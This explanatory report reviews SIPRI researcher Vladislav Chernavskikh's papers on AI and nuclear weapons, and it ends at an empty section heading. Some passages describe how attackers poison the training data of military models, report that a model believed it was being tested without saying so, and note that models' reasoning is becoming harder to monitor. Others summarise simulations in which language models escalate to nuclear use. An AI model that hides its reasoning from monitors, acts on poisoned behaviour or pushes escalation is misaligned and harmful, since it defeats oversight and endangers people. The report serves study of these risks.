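# Vladislav Chernavskikh and his work on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence

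## His training, his posts and his place at SIPRI

Vladislav Chernavskikh works on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute in Sweden that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. Between September 2024 and October 2025 he wrote four papers, one alone and three with colleagues, on how artificial intelligence could affect nuclear forces and crises between nuclear-armed states. SIPRI calls this subject the AI–nuclear nexus. The term covers all the points at which AI touches nuclear weapons, including computers that could launch missiles on their own, AI in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear weapons, and software that picks out submarines from sonar noise.

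### Education and career

According to SIPRI's staff page, Chernavskikh has a B.A. in international relations from Ural Federal University in Yekaterinburg, Russia, and two master's degrees. One is in weapons of mass destruction (WMD) non-proliferation, nuclear policy and global security, from MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow. The other is in non-proliferation and terrorism studies, from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, in California.

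Before joining SIPRI, Chernavskikh was a graduate research assistant at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and an intern in the WMD branch of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. He was also a research associate at the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS), a think tank in Moscow, where he worked on non-proliferation, arms control and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The staff page gives no dates for these jobs or for his arrival at SIPRI. He was there by September 2024, when SIPRI (2024) published the first of the four papers with a note describing him as a research assistant.

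His title seems to have changed since. SIPRI's *Weapons of mass destruction* page, which introduces his programme, lists him as a researcher. His staff page and his profile on the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's site still list him as a research assistant, probably because nobody has updated them.

Chernavskikh helps to coordinate SIPRI's work in the EU consortium, a group of research centres and think tanks that promotes the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI is one of the six institutes that manage the consortium. He also helps to coordinate SIPRI's work with the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, where SIPRI chairs a working group on nuclear disarmament in policy and international law.

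The staff page gives his expertise as the international non-proliferation and disarmament architecture, regional nuclear non-proliferation issues, and nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia. It doesn't list AI, but the page has an old job title, so its list of interests may well be out of date too. None of his three degrees is technical, however, and the 2024 paper bases its explanation of machine learning on introductory material, including web explainers by Amazon Web Services and an IBM edition of *Machine Learning for Dummies*. He therefore has first-hand expertise in nuclear issues, while his writing on AI is about as reliable as the sources he cites for it.

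In 2026 he returned to his listed field with *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* (2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook that he wrote with Tytti Erästö, Vitaly Fedchenko and Wilfred Wan. They found little sign, at the end of 2025, that China, Russia and the United States were about to negotiate on arms control in any format. New START, the last treaty that limited Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. They also argue that the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 damaged non-proliferation, the cause the attackers invoked, by ending the International Atomic Energy Agency's continuous monitoring. The chapter has no section on AI, which has a separate chapter in the yearbook.

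A SIPRI list of publications on nuclear subjects includes nothing by Chernavskikh from before September 2024, and it is unclear whether he published anything in Moscow or Monterey. His public appearances are also hard to trace. In January 2026 SIPRI helped to organize a conference in Geneva on nuclear risks and emerging technologies, a subject close to his own work. Four of the institute's experts took part, but its newsletter does not name them, so he may have been one of them.

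### SIPRI's earlier work on AI and nuclear weapons

SIPRI was founded in 1966. It uses open sources to produce data, analysis and recommendations for policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public. These sources cover most of its subjects well, such as military budgets and arms sales, but they contain less about AI in nuclear forces because states keep their nuclear plans secret. Chernavskikh concedes in the 2024 paper that information on plans to bring AI into nuclear forces is "severely limited". Researchers outside government therefore have to infer a good deal from contracts, speeches and how armies use AI for other purposes.

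SIPRI had been studying AI and nuclear risk for some years before Chernavskikh's first paper. In May 2019 it published a volume of essays on the subject from Euro-Atlantic perspectives, edited by Vincent Boulanin, who now directs the institute's programme on the governance of AI. In June 2020 Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues followed with a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They collected data on what the nuclear-armed states were doing with AI and examined how the technology could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. They also drew on SIPRI workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, each on the rivalries of its own region, and on a fourth in New York that brought the regions together. Arms control specialists met there with AI experts and scholars of nuclear strategy.

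In the 2024 paper, Chernavskikh cites that study when he describes what AI systems do, and again as evidence that all nine nuclear-armed states want AI for their armed forces. But the study came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and he gives the rapid progress in machine learning since then as the reason to look at the subject again.

### The four papers

The first, *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence: Technological Promises and Practical Realities* (September 2024), is the only one Chernavskikh wrote alone. It is about what could slow the use of AI in nuclear forces. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (March 2025), by Fei Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, proposes rules. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), which he wrote with Jules Palayer, is about how AI in conventional forces could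 lead to nuclear use. The last, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (October 2025), by Su, Chernavskikh, Wan and Lora Saalman, is also about rules.

His co-authors supply much of the expertise that his own training lacks. Palayer works on the regulation of AI in SIPRI's AI governance programme. Su is a senior researcher in the China and Asia security programme. She and Saalman both co-wrote the 2020 study, so by the time they worked on the October 2025 paper they had been writing about AI and nuclear weapons for at least five years. Wan directs the weapons of mass destruction programme and specializes in reducing nuclear risk. Chernavskikh and his co-authors share responsibility for the arguments in the three joint papers, so those arguments can't be treated as his personal views.

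The German Federal Foreign Office funded the September 2024, March 2025 and October 2025 papers. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the June 2025 paper. Neither funder sells AI or owns nuclear weapons, though Germany, as a NATO member, relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

### The nuclear terms

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. SIPRI (2026) estimates in its yearbook summary that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States held almost 86 per cent of them.

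| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or very few | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or very few | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or very few | 60 | 60 |

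(Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. All the figures are estimates, and Israel's and North Korea's are presumably among the rougher ones.)

For most of the rest of this report, the size of a nuclear arsenal matters less than whether enough of it would survive an attack. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state confident that it has this ability can wait in a crisis, because an enemy that strikes first will still suffer retaliation.

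Hiding missile launchers works well because an attacker has to find and destroy every one to disarm a state. Suppose a state has ten mobile launchers, and an attacker has an even chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 90 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still about 65 per cent. At 99 per cent, it drops to about 10 per cent. So the attacker needs near-perfect surveillance before a disarming strike looks attractive, and most of the defender's loss of confidence comes from the last few percentage points of accuracy. In practice the outcomes are not independent, which is worse for the defender because one new way of detecting launchers could expose all ten at once. This is a large part of why people who study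 nuclear weapons care about AI that analyses satellite images or sonar.

*Counterforce* means targeting an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, instead of its cities. Counterforce weapons need not be nuclear. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several airbases deep inside Russia with over 100 drones smuggled into the country. According to SIPRI's yearbook summary, the attack damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to attack, since Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. But Russia still lost part of its nuclear force and had to disperse its strategic bombers. The AI–nuclear nexus includes conventional weapons because of cases like this.

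*Strategic stability* is the least clearly defined of these terms. Narrowly, it means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Some broader definitions also require that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Chernavskikh uses the term in the 2024 paper without defining it, as people in the field often do, but the choice of definition can affect whether a technology is judged destabilizing. Suppose an AI system makes a rival's submarines somewhat easier to find, but enough would still survive to retaliate. Neither side gains a reason to attack, so the situation is stable under the narrow definition. But the rival may respond by building more submarines and warheads, which would make it unstable under the broad one. A SIPRI research policy paper announced in January 2026, on how conflict across several military domains could turn nuclear, urges nuclear-armed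 states to revisit the concept.

*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide and carry their orders to nuclear forces. In outline, satellites and radars detect and track a launch. Officers judge whether the signal is real and inform the head of state or government, who decides whether to respond. Any order then has to reach crews in silos, submarines and aircraft in a form they can verify. NC3 is part of second-strike capability because missiles that survive an attack are useless if the order to fire them never arrives.

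The whole sequence may have to happen very fast. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast takes less. Some states keep the option of *launch on warning*, which means firing their missiles after they detect an incoming attack but before it lands. This prevents silo-based missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it depends on the warning being right. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

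Software has been part of this system since the cold war, when the Soviet Union and the United States both used *rule-based AI*, the 2024 paper's term for programs that follow rules written by their developers. In missile early warning, these programs identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and human operators then check the result.

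## September 2024: what could slow the use of AI in nuclear forces

Earlier researchers had mostly asked what AI could do for nuclear forces and how that would affect stability. In a paper SIPRI published in September 2024, Chernavskikh asks how far nuclear-armed states are likely to go in using it, and what might hold them back. He finds many obstacles, including that the technology is unreliable, data on nuclear matters is scarce, and some of these states can't easily get the chips. His argument starts from the difference between the software already in early-warning systems and the newer kinds.

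### Rule-based and advanced AI

Chernavskikh calls rule-based programs, such as those used in early warning, predictable and transparent. When one makes a mistake, an engineer can look for the faulty rule. But developers have to keep updating the rules for new situations, so armed forces use these programs for narrow tasks, such as combining data from several sensors or transmitting launch orders securely.

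In machine learning, developers supply examples and an algorithm finds patterns in them. It goes through the data many times, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that store those patterns, until the outputs are close to the expected ones. The trained model then applies the patterns to new data. Deep learning does this with large neural networks, which can capture more complex patterns in images, speech or sonar signals. In 2017 Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network whose results improve predictably with more data and computing power. It led to *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers train on huge data sets and can then adapt to a particular field with a much smaller one. The language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples.

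Chernavskikh calls all of this "advanced AI", a term that covers both a program that classifies sonar noise and a language model that advises a general. The sonar program can run on modest hardware and can't invent historical precedents. The term's breadth causes some trouble because many of the projects he found resemble the sonar program, while several of the obstacles he describes mainly affect large language models.

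### What nuclear-armed states were trying

Because states keep their nuclear plans secret, Chernavskikh looks at military AI in general for clues about what they might want in their nuclear forces. Much of the activity was under water. In 2024 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a system for detecting underwater threats. They had developed it in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing underwater drones. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were studying how AI could process sonar data faster to track Chinese submarines. None of these projects controls a nuclear weapon, but better detection could weaken a rival's second-strike capability because missile submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to find.

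An American intelligence agency also planned a $700 million programme to label satellite images to train AI models, and India planned to launch 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. Using AI to analyse satellite images could help locate missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers. In 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study military uses of generative AI, and China was reportedly using Baidu's language model, Ernie Bot, to improve combat simulations and support decisions.

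Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone often described as a torpedo, is the example closest to an actual nuclear weapon. Russia designed it to travel autonomously, and in February 2024 Vladimir Putin said in a speech that it had nearly finished testing. Chernavskikh lists it among the uses of advanced AI for delivering nuclear weapons, but the only source he cites is Putin's speech. A drone can be called autonomous whatever kind of software steers it, and rule-based navigation might be enough to get Poseidon across an ocean. Poseidon is therefore weak evidence that Russia has put machine learning into a nuclear weapon, though it is good evidence that Russia wants one that travels without a crew.

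Chernavskikh says that none of the projects in the survey amounted to a fully operational advanced AI capability, though the experiments pointed towards more use. Military AI in general could also be a poor guide to AI in nuclear forces, because nuclear commanders may be far more cautious than the rest of the armed forces, or a secret programme may be well ahead of anything in open sources.

### Invented output, opacity and manipulated data

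Foundation models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they confidently produce false output with no basis in their training data. A language model may invent a fact, and a vision model may mislabel an object in a satellite image. Chernavskikh quotes the chief technology officer of the CIA, who suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". In early warning, a hallucination could cause a false alarm.

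The error rate would have to be very low. Suppose a model checks sensor data for an attack once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the model would raise a false alarm about once every two years. No state has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so every alarm so far would have been false. Rule-based systems can give false alarms too, which is one reason operators check them. But engineers can trace a rule-based system's mistake and correct the rule, which they can't do reliably with a model that has billions of parameters.

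This opacity has changed less since 2024 than the other obstacles. A leader with a few minutes to decide has no time to work out why a model classified a signal as an attack. Operators might then ignore a correct output because they distrust the system, or accept a wrong one without checking it (automation bias, discussed in the June 2025 paper). Techniques for explaining a model's output existed in 2024, but they reduced the model's performance. Chernavskikh thought that further research might solve the problem, and cited a May 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers extracted interpretable features from one of the company's Claude models.

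Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously focused on breaking networks into understandable components and now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a military used models like these to assess a warning, an officer could read a clear explanation that left out much of how the model reached its assessment.

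Researchers now have better tools for looking inside models than they had in 2024. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. The tool showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret.

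Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what most neurons do is far from knowing how the whole model will behave in a new situation. The new tools would probably help investigators work out afterwards why a model had raised a false alarm, but they are much less useful to a president who has ten minutes to decide how to respond.

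The last technical problem Chernavskikh describes is deliberate attack. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, for example by adding mislabelled images that teach a model to classify a certain missile launcher as a lorry. In input manipulation, the attacker alters what the finished model receives, perhaps with camouflage designed to confuse it. Attackers may also be able to extract secret training data from a military model. Chernavskikh found that defences were generally inadequate, and that making a system more resistant to such attacks often made it worse at detecting new threats.

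These problems matter for his forecast only if governments take them seriously, and he has some evidence that they did. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry saw the lack of transparency and robustness as a major constraint on using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. This evidence is the most useful because it concerns nuclear forces directly. Chinese experts also doubted that their armed forces could develop trustworthy AI. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles.

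### Old systems and scarce nuclear data

Armed forces would also have to modify their existing systems extensively to use foundation models, and for nuclear weapons they tend to value reliability and security above speed. Chernavskikh cites experts who expect states to keep relying on rule-based AI for this reason. The need to modify existing systems has probably become a smaller obstacle in the United States, which is modernizing its NC3, because it's easier to leave room for AI in a new system than to fit it into an old one. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that this modernization makes the question of how to add AI more pressing.

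The shortage of data is harder to fix. There have been few crises between nuclear-armed states, and most of the famous ones date from the cold war, when two superpowers dominated, whereas today's crises could involve three or more nuclear-armed states. The only nuclear attacks, in August 1945, were on a country that had no nuclear weapons. A *decision-support system*, which describes a situation, predicts what may follow or recommends an action, would therefore have almost no real cases to learn from. Simulations can produce more cases, but Chernavskikh warns that an AI system used in war games may only repeat what it has already learned.

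How much the shortage of data matters depends on the task. Navies can record submarines and passing ships every day, so a sonar classifier has plenty of data. Early-warning satellites observe missile tests and space launches but have never observed a large attack. Advice in a nuclear crisis is the hardest case. A language model can give fluent advice even without real examples to train on, because its training text includes a great deal of history and strategy. A state could therefore install such a system despite the shortage, but nobody could measure how good its advice was, which is a strong reason for caution.

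Secrecy makes the problem worse. Some American officials have suggested adding classified nuclear data to foundation models, but few people are allowed to see that data, so few could check the result. Chernavskikh adds that this would make it harder to say who was accountable for a decision.

Nuclear doctrine is also deliberately ambiguous. A government may promise to defend its vital interests without saying exactly what they are, so that an enemy can't know how far it can safely go. A model trained on official statements can't reliably learn what would trigger a nuclear response, because officials wrote the statements to leave that unclear. In some cases the leaders themselves may not have decided. Human analysts have the same difficulty, so this is an argument against trusting any confident prediction of when a rival will use nuclear weapons. It matters for AI mainly because a machine's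 prediction may include a probability that looks precise.

### Chips, talent and industry

A state that wants AI in its nuclear forces also needs skilled people, data and computing power, and in 2024 a few countries had most of them. Chernavskikh reports that developers in the United States had created 109 foundation models by the end of 2023, compared with 20 in China and 8 in the United Kingdom. He also reports that 92 per cent of the value of the world's semiconductor supply chain was in the United States (39 per cent) and allied places such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan (53 per cent). Both sets of figures are now out of date, and the semiconductor figures were already old in 2024 because they come from a study published in January 2021.

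These shares gave the United States and its allies some control over who could build advanced AI. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking technology to China. Western sanctions after February 2022 cut Russia off from good foreign hardware, and the Russian government scaled back its AI plans to focus first on making its own microelectronics. Chernavskikh concludes that some nuclear-armed states may not be able to afford advanced AI, or may not find it worth the cost in the nuclear domain.

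This argument already had a weakness in 2024. Elsewhere in the paper, Chernavskikh says that most military AI uses older kinds of machine learning that need much less computing power, and that militaries probably won't use the most advanced chips even for foundation models. If so, a shortage of those chips would do little to prevent the sonar and satellite projects that threaten second-strike capability most directly. It would mainly hold back states that want to train large models of their own.

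Even those states can now avoid much of the cost by using *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models take to match scores that publicly available closed models have already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The real gap may be bigger, because companies may have stronger unreleased models. But a general staff that wants help with planning can probably accept a model that is a few months behind.

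Chernavskikh doesn't discuss downloadable models as a way around the shortage of chips and talent, though he could have in 2024. Meta had released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B two months before his paper came out, and by Raschka's measure the model was only 71 days behind at launch.

A state that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than it would need to train one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 3 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model would need at least 22 of them, plus some for working memory. Training a model of this size takes many thousands of chips, and sanctions are much less likely to stop a nuclear-armed state from getting a few dozen.

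Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that when Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days. A nuclear headquarters would have far fewer users than a public service.

Downloadable models therefore weaken the resource argument a good deal, at least for language models. They don't solve the shortage of nuclear data, since Moonshot has no more data on nuclear war than anyone else. They may also make data poisoning harder to rule out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully documented its training data. A state using one would have to trust a foreign company's data without being able to inspect it.

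It could inspect the model, and the new interpretability tools may help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their tool could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. They have also released versions of the tool for popular open models. But a search that sometimes finds a hidden flaw can't prove that a model has none, and a nuclear force would want something close to proof.

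### Whether adoption was inevitable

After his survey, Chernavskikh writes that nobody should treat the military use of advanced AI as "inevitable", and that it will certainly not spread to everything armed forces do. He bases this claim about armed forces in general on the obstacles he describes next. He expects these obstacles to matter more in the nuclear domain, where a failure would have much worse consequences.

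The forecast looks poor for ordinary military work in the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper 2026) quotes an official who said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 had been using generative AI early in the second Trump administration. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gives a higher number, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million users in total. On either count, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform, less than three years after Hicks said that most such systems were not ready.

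Much of the Pentagon's use of AI is office work. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT added in August 2026 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. But the department also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, and into special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. It is also short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Harper that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Chernavskikh expected hardware to be a problem chiefly for states outside the American alliance system, but by 2026 demand for the models had made it a problem for the Pentagon as well.

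None of this shows that a language model is used in American nuclear command. In November 2026 Agahi still described US early-warning systems as semi-automated and the integration of AI into NC3 as a question to be settled during modernization. Chernavskikh's forecast has therefore held up better for nuclear forces than for armed forces in general, as far as outsiders can tell. Outsiders know less about the other eight nuclear-armed states. A staff officer who uses a language model to summarize intelligence could also influence a nuclear decision without any change to the warning system.

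## June 2025: how AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear use

The 2024 paper is about AI in nuclear forces. In June 2025, Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined AI in the rest of the armed forces in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. They argue that software that advises generals or guides conventional weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it isn't connected to nuclear forces. Public promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons mostly don't cover such software, because they concern the decision to use those weapons.

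### Escalation and entanglement

Chernavskikh and Palayer define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that at least one side considers critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation is *deliberate* when a state intends it, perhaps because it is losing a conventional war or believes a nuclear attack on it is imminent. It is *inadvertent* when a state acts on purpose but doesn't expect its action to escalate the conflict, usually because it has misjudged what its rival will tolerate. It is *accidental* when it results from a mistake or an unauthorized act, such as a missile launched in error.

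AI in conventional forces probably matters most for inadvertent escalation, because of *entanglement*, the sharing of sensors, launchers or command links between conventional and nuclear forces. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If a country disables a satellite because it helps the enemy shoot down conventional missiles, the enemy also loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and may conclude that one is coming. The paper suggests that AI could help a state carry out a cyberattack of this kind. It gives no case in which AI has done so, and its claim is that AI worsens a risk that existed long before machine learning.

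### Advice from machines

The paper describes two ways AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear use. The first is through decision-support systems. A system that recommends an attack can push a leader towards escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that a system that only describes a situation, for example by putting reports from many sensors on one map, can do so too, because wording and layout affect how threatening the situation looks. If the system is opaque, its users may not notice that it has left out something important.

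*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it critically, makes this worse. This bias predates machine learning. The authors cite a study of the American Patriot air-defence system, which in 2003 shot down a British and an American aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. Even officers who fully understand a system may have no time to check its output.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter, even with a human in the loop. The warning model imagined earlier raises a false alarm about once every two years. If operators catch 99 per cent of its false alarms, one gets past them about every 200 years. If they have come to trust the model and catch only half, one gets past them about every four years.

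Chernavskikh and Palayer also doubt that AI can read intentions. Software can use physics to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but it is much harder to infer from data whether an enemy is bluffing, and deterrence depends on such judgements. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the Oko satellite warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that a real first strike would have involved far more.

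The authors write that AI, at least for now, can't doubt in this way. Petrov's case is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because Oko used no machine learning and a programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles as a rule. But nobody can write down in advance every good reason for disbelieving an alarm. One officer's correct judgment is also little evidence of how often others would judge correctly. Still, the case is a good argument for having someone in the chain who feels free to disbelieve the machine, and automation bias would erode that freedom.

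AI may also leave leaders less time to judge each development, because battles speed up if software on both sides finds targets and plans attacks faster. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines an extreme case in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel in 2030. Each side's AI interprets the other's response as aggression, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. The scenario helps show how the steps might connect, but it is fictional. It also depends on more than bad advice from AI, since the Taiwanese system deploys missile batteries automatically.

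However, AI could also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the October report that Chernavskikh co-wrote. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and analysts need four to assess the warning, a leader has six minutes to decide. Software that did the same work in one minute would leave nine. So AI in a state's own warning system tends to give its leaders more time to decide, while AI in its enemy's weapons tends to give them less. Outsiders don't have the data to say which effect is larger, and the extra minutes help only if someone uses them to check the warning.

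Lost time is most dangerous where a state can launch on warning. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that Russia and the United States have this posture and France doesn't. They add that China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons first and usually store warheads apart from their launchers. A state that has to fit its warheads before launching can't respond to a false alarm within minutes. But this difference between states may be shrinking. Su and colleagues report an American claim that China may be moving towards launch on warning. They also report that India is putting Agni missiles in canisters, which would let it keep warheads fitted.

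The risk also depends on who can order a nuclear strike. In France, Russia and the United States the leader alone can, whereas China may require the agreement of a collective body. Where one person decides, a single misleading briefing could be enough to lead to a strike. The June paper therefore suggests several layers of human authorization. These would help less if everyone involved had read the same AI-generated summary, and they would take time that a state planning to launch on warning doesn't have.

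### Whether language models escalate more than people

As evidence that AI advice could be dangerous, Chernavskikh and Palayer write that language models in a 2024 study of fictional nuclear scenarios often chose more escalatory options than human participants. The study they cite, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had no human participants.

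Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight invented countries, all run by the same language model. On each of 14 turns, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations (one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All the models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation by the end.

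Models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely launched nuclear attacks. In the neutral scenario, such attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, or about 1.2 per simulation, and 0.20 per cent of Llama 2's. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training.

Rivera and colleagues make their only comparison with people in the discussion, where they cite other research to say that humans tend to be more cautious in similar war games and real situations. Chernavskikh and Palayer may have had this remark in mind, or they may have confused the study with another by some of the same researchers.

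The other study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, did compare models with people. The researchers gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between China and the United States near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. The game had 21 possible actions over two moves, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9.

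The results on aggression were mixed. In the first move, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The second move showed no clear pattern. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory choices, 65 per cent then made aggressive ones, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models, though the margins of error are wide. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change how the models played.

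The best comparison available in June 2025 therefore supported only the claim that some models are more aggressive than experts on some choices, which is weaker than the claim in the SIPRI paper.

Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and told only the side whose action it had replaced that this was an accident.

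Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, although strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

Time limits changed the results a great deal. Claude won all its games without a deadline and only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 per cent. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose by the deadline. This bears on the SIPRI authors' worry about time, because a military could test a model without time pressure, find it cautious, and get very different advice in a crisis. But Payne's simulation had no human players either, and a game with a winner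 may reward escalation more than a real crisis would.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to advise a real nuclear-armed state on which of five responses to choose. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

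The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A commander who asks once and gets a confident answer won't see that a second attempt might have produced a different one. This inconsistency is a problem even if models are, on average, no more aggressive than generals. None of these studies can settle whether they are, because the only one with human players used models that are now several generations old and offered them no nuclear weapons.

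### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

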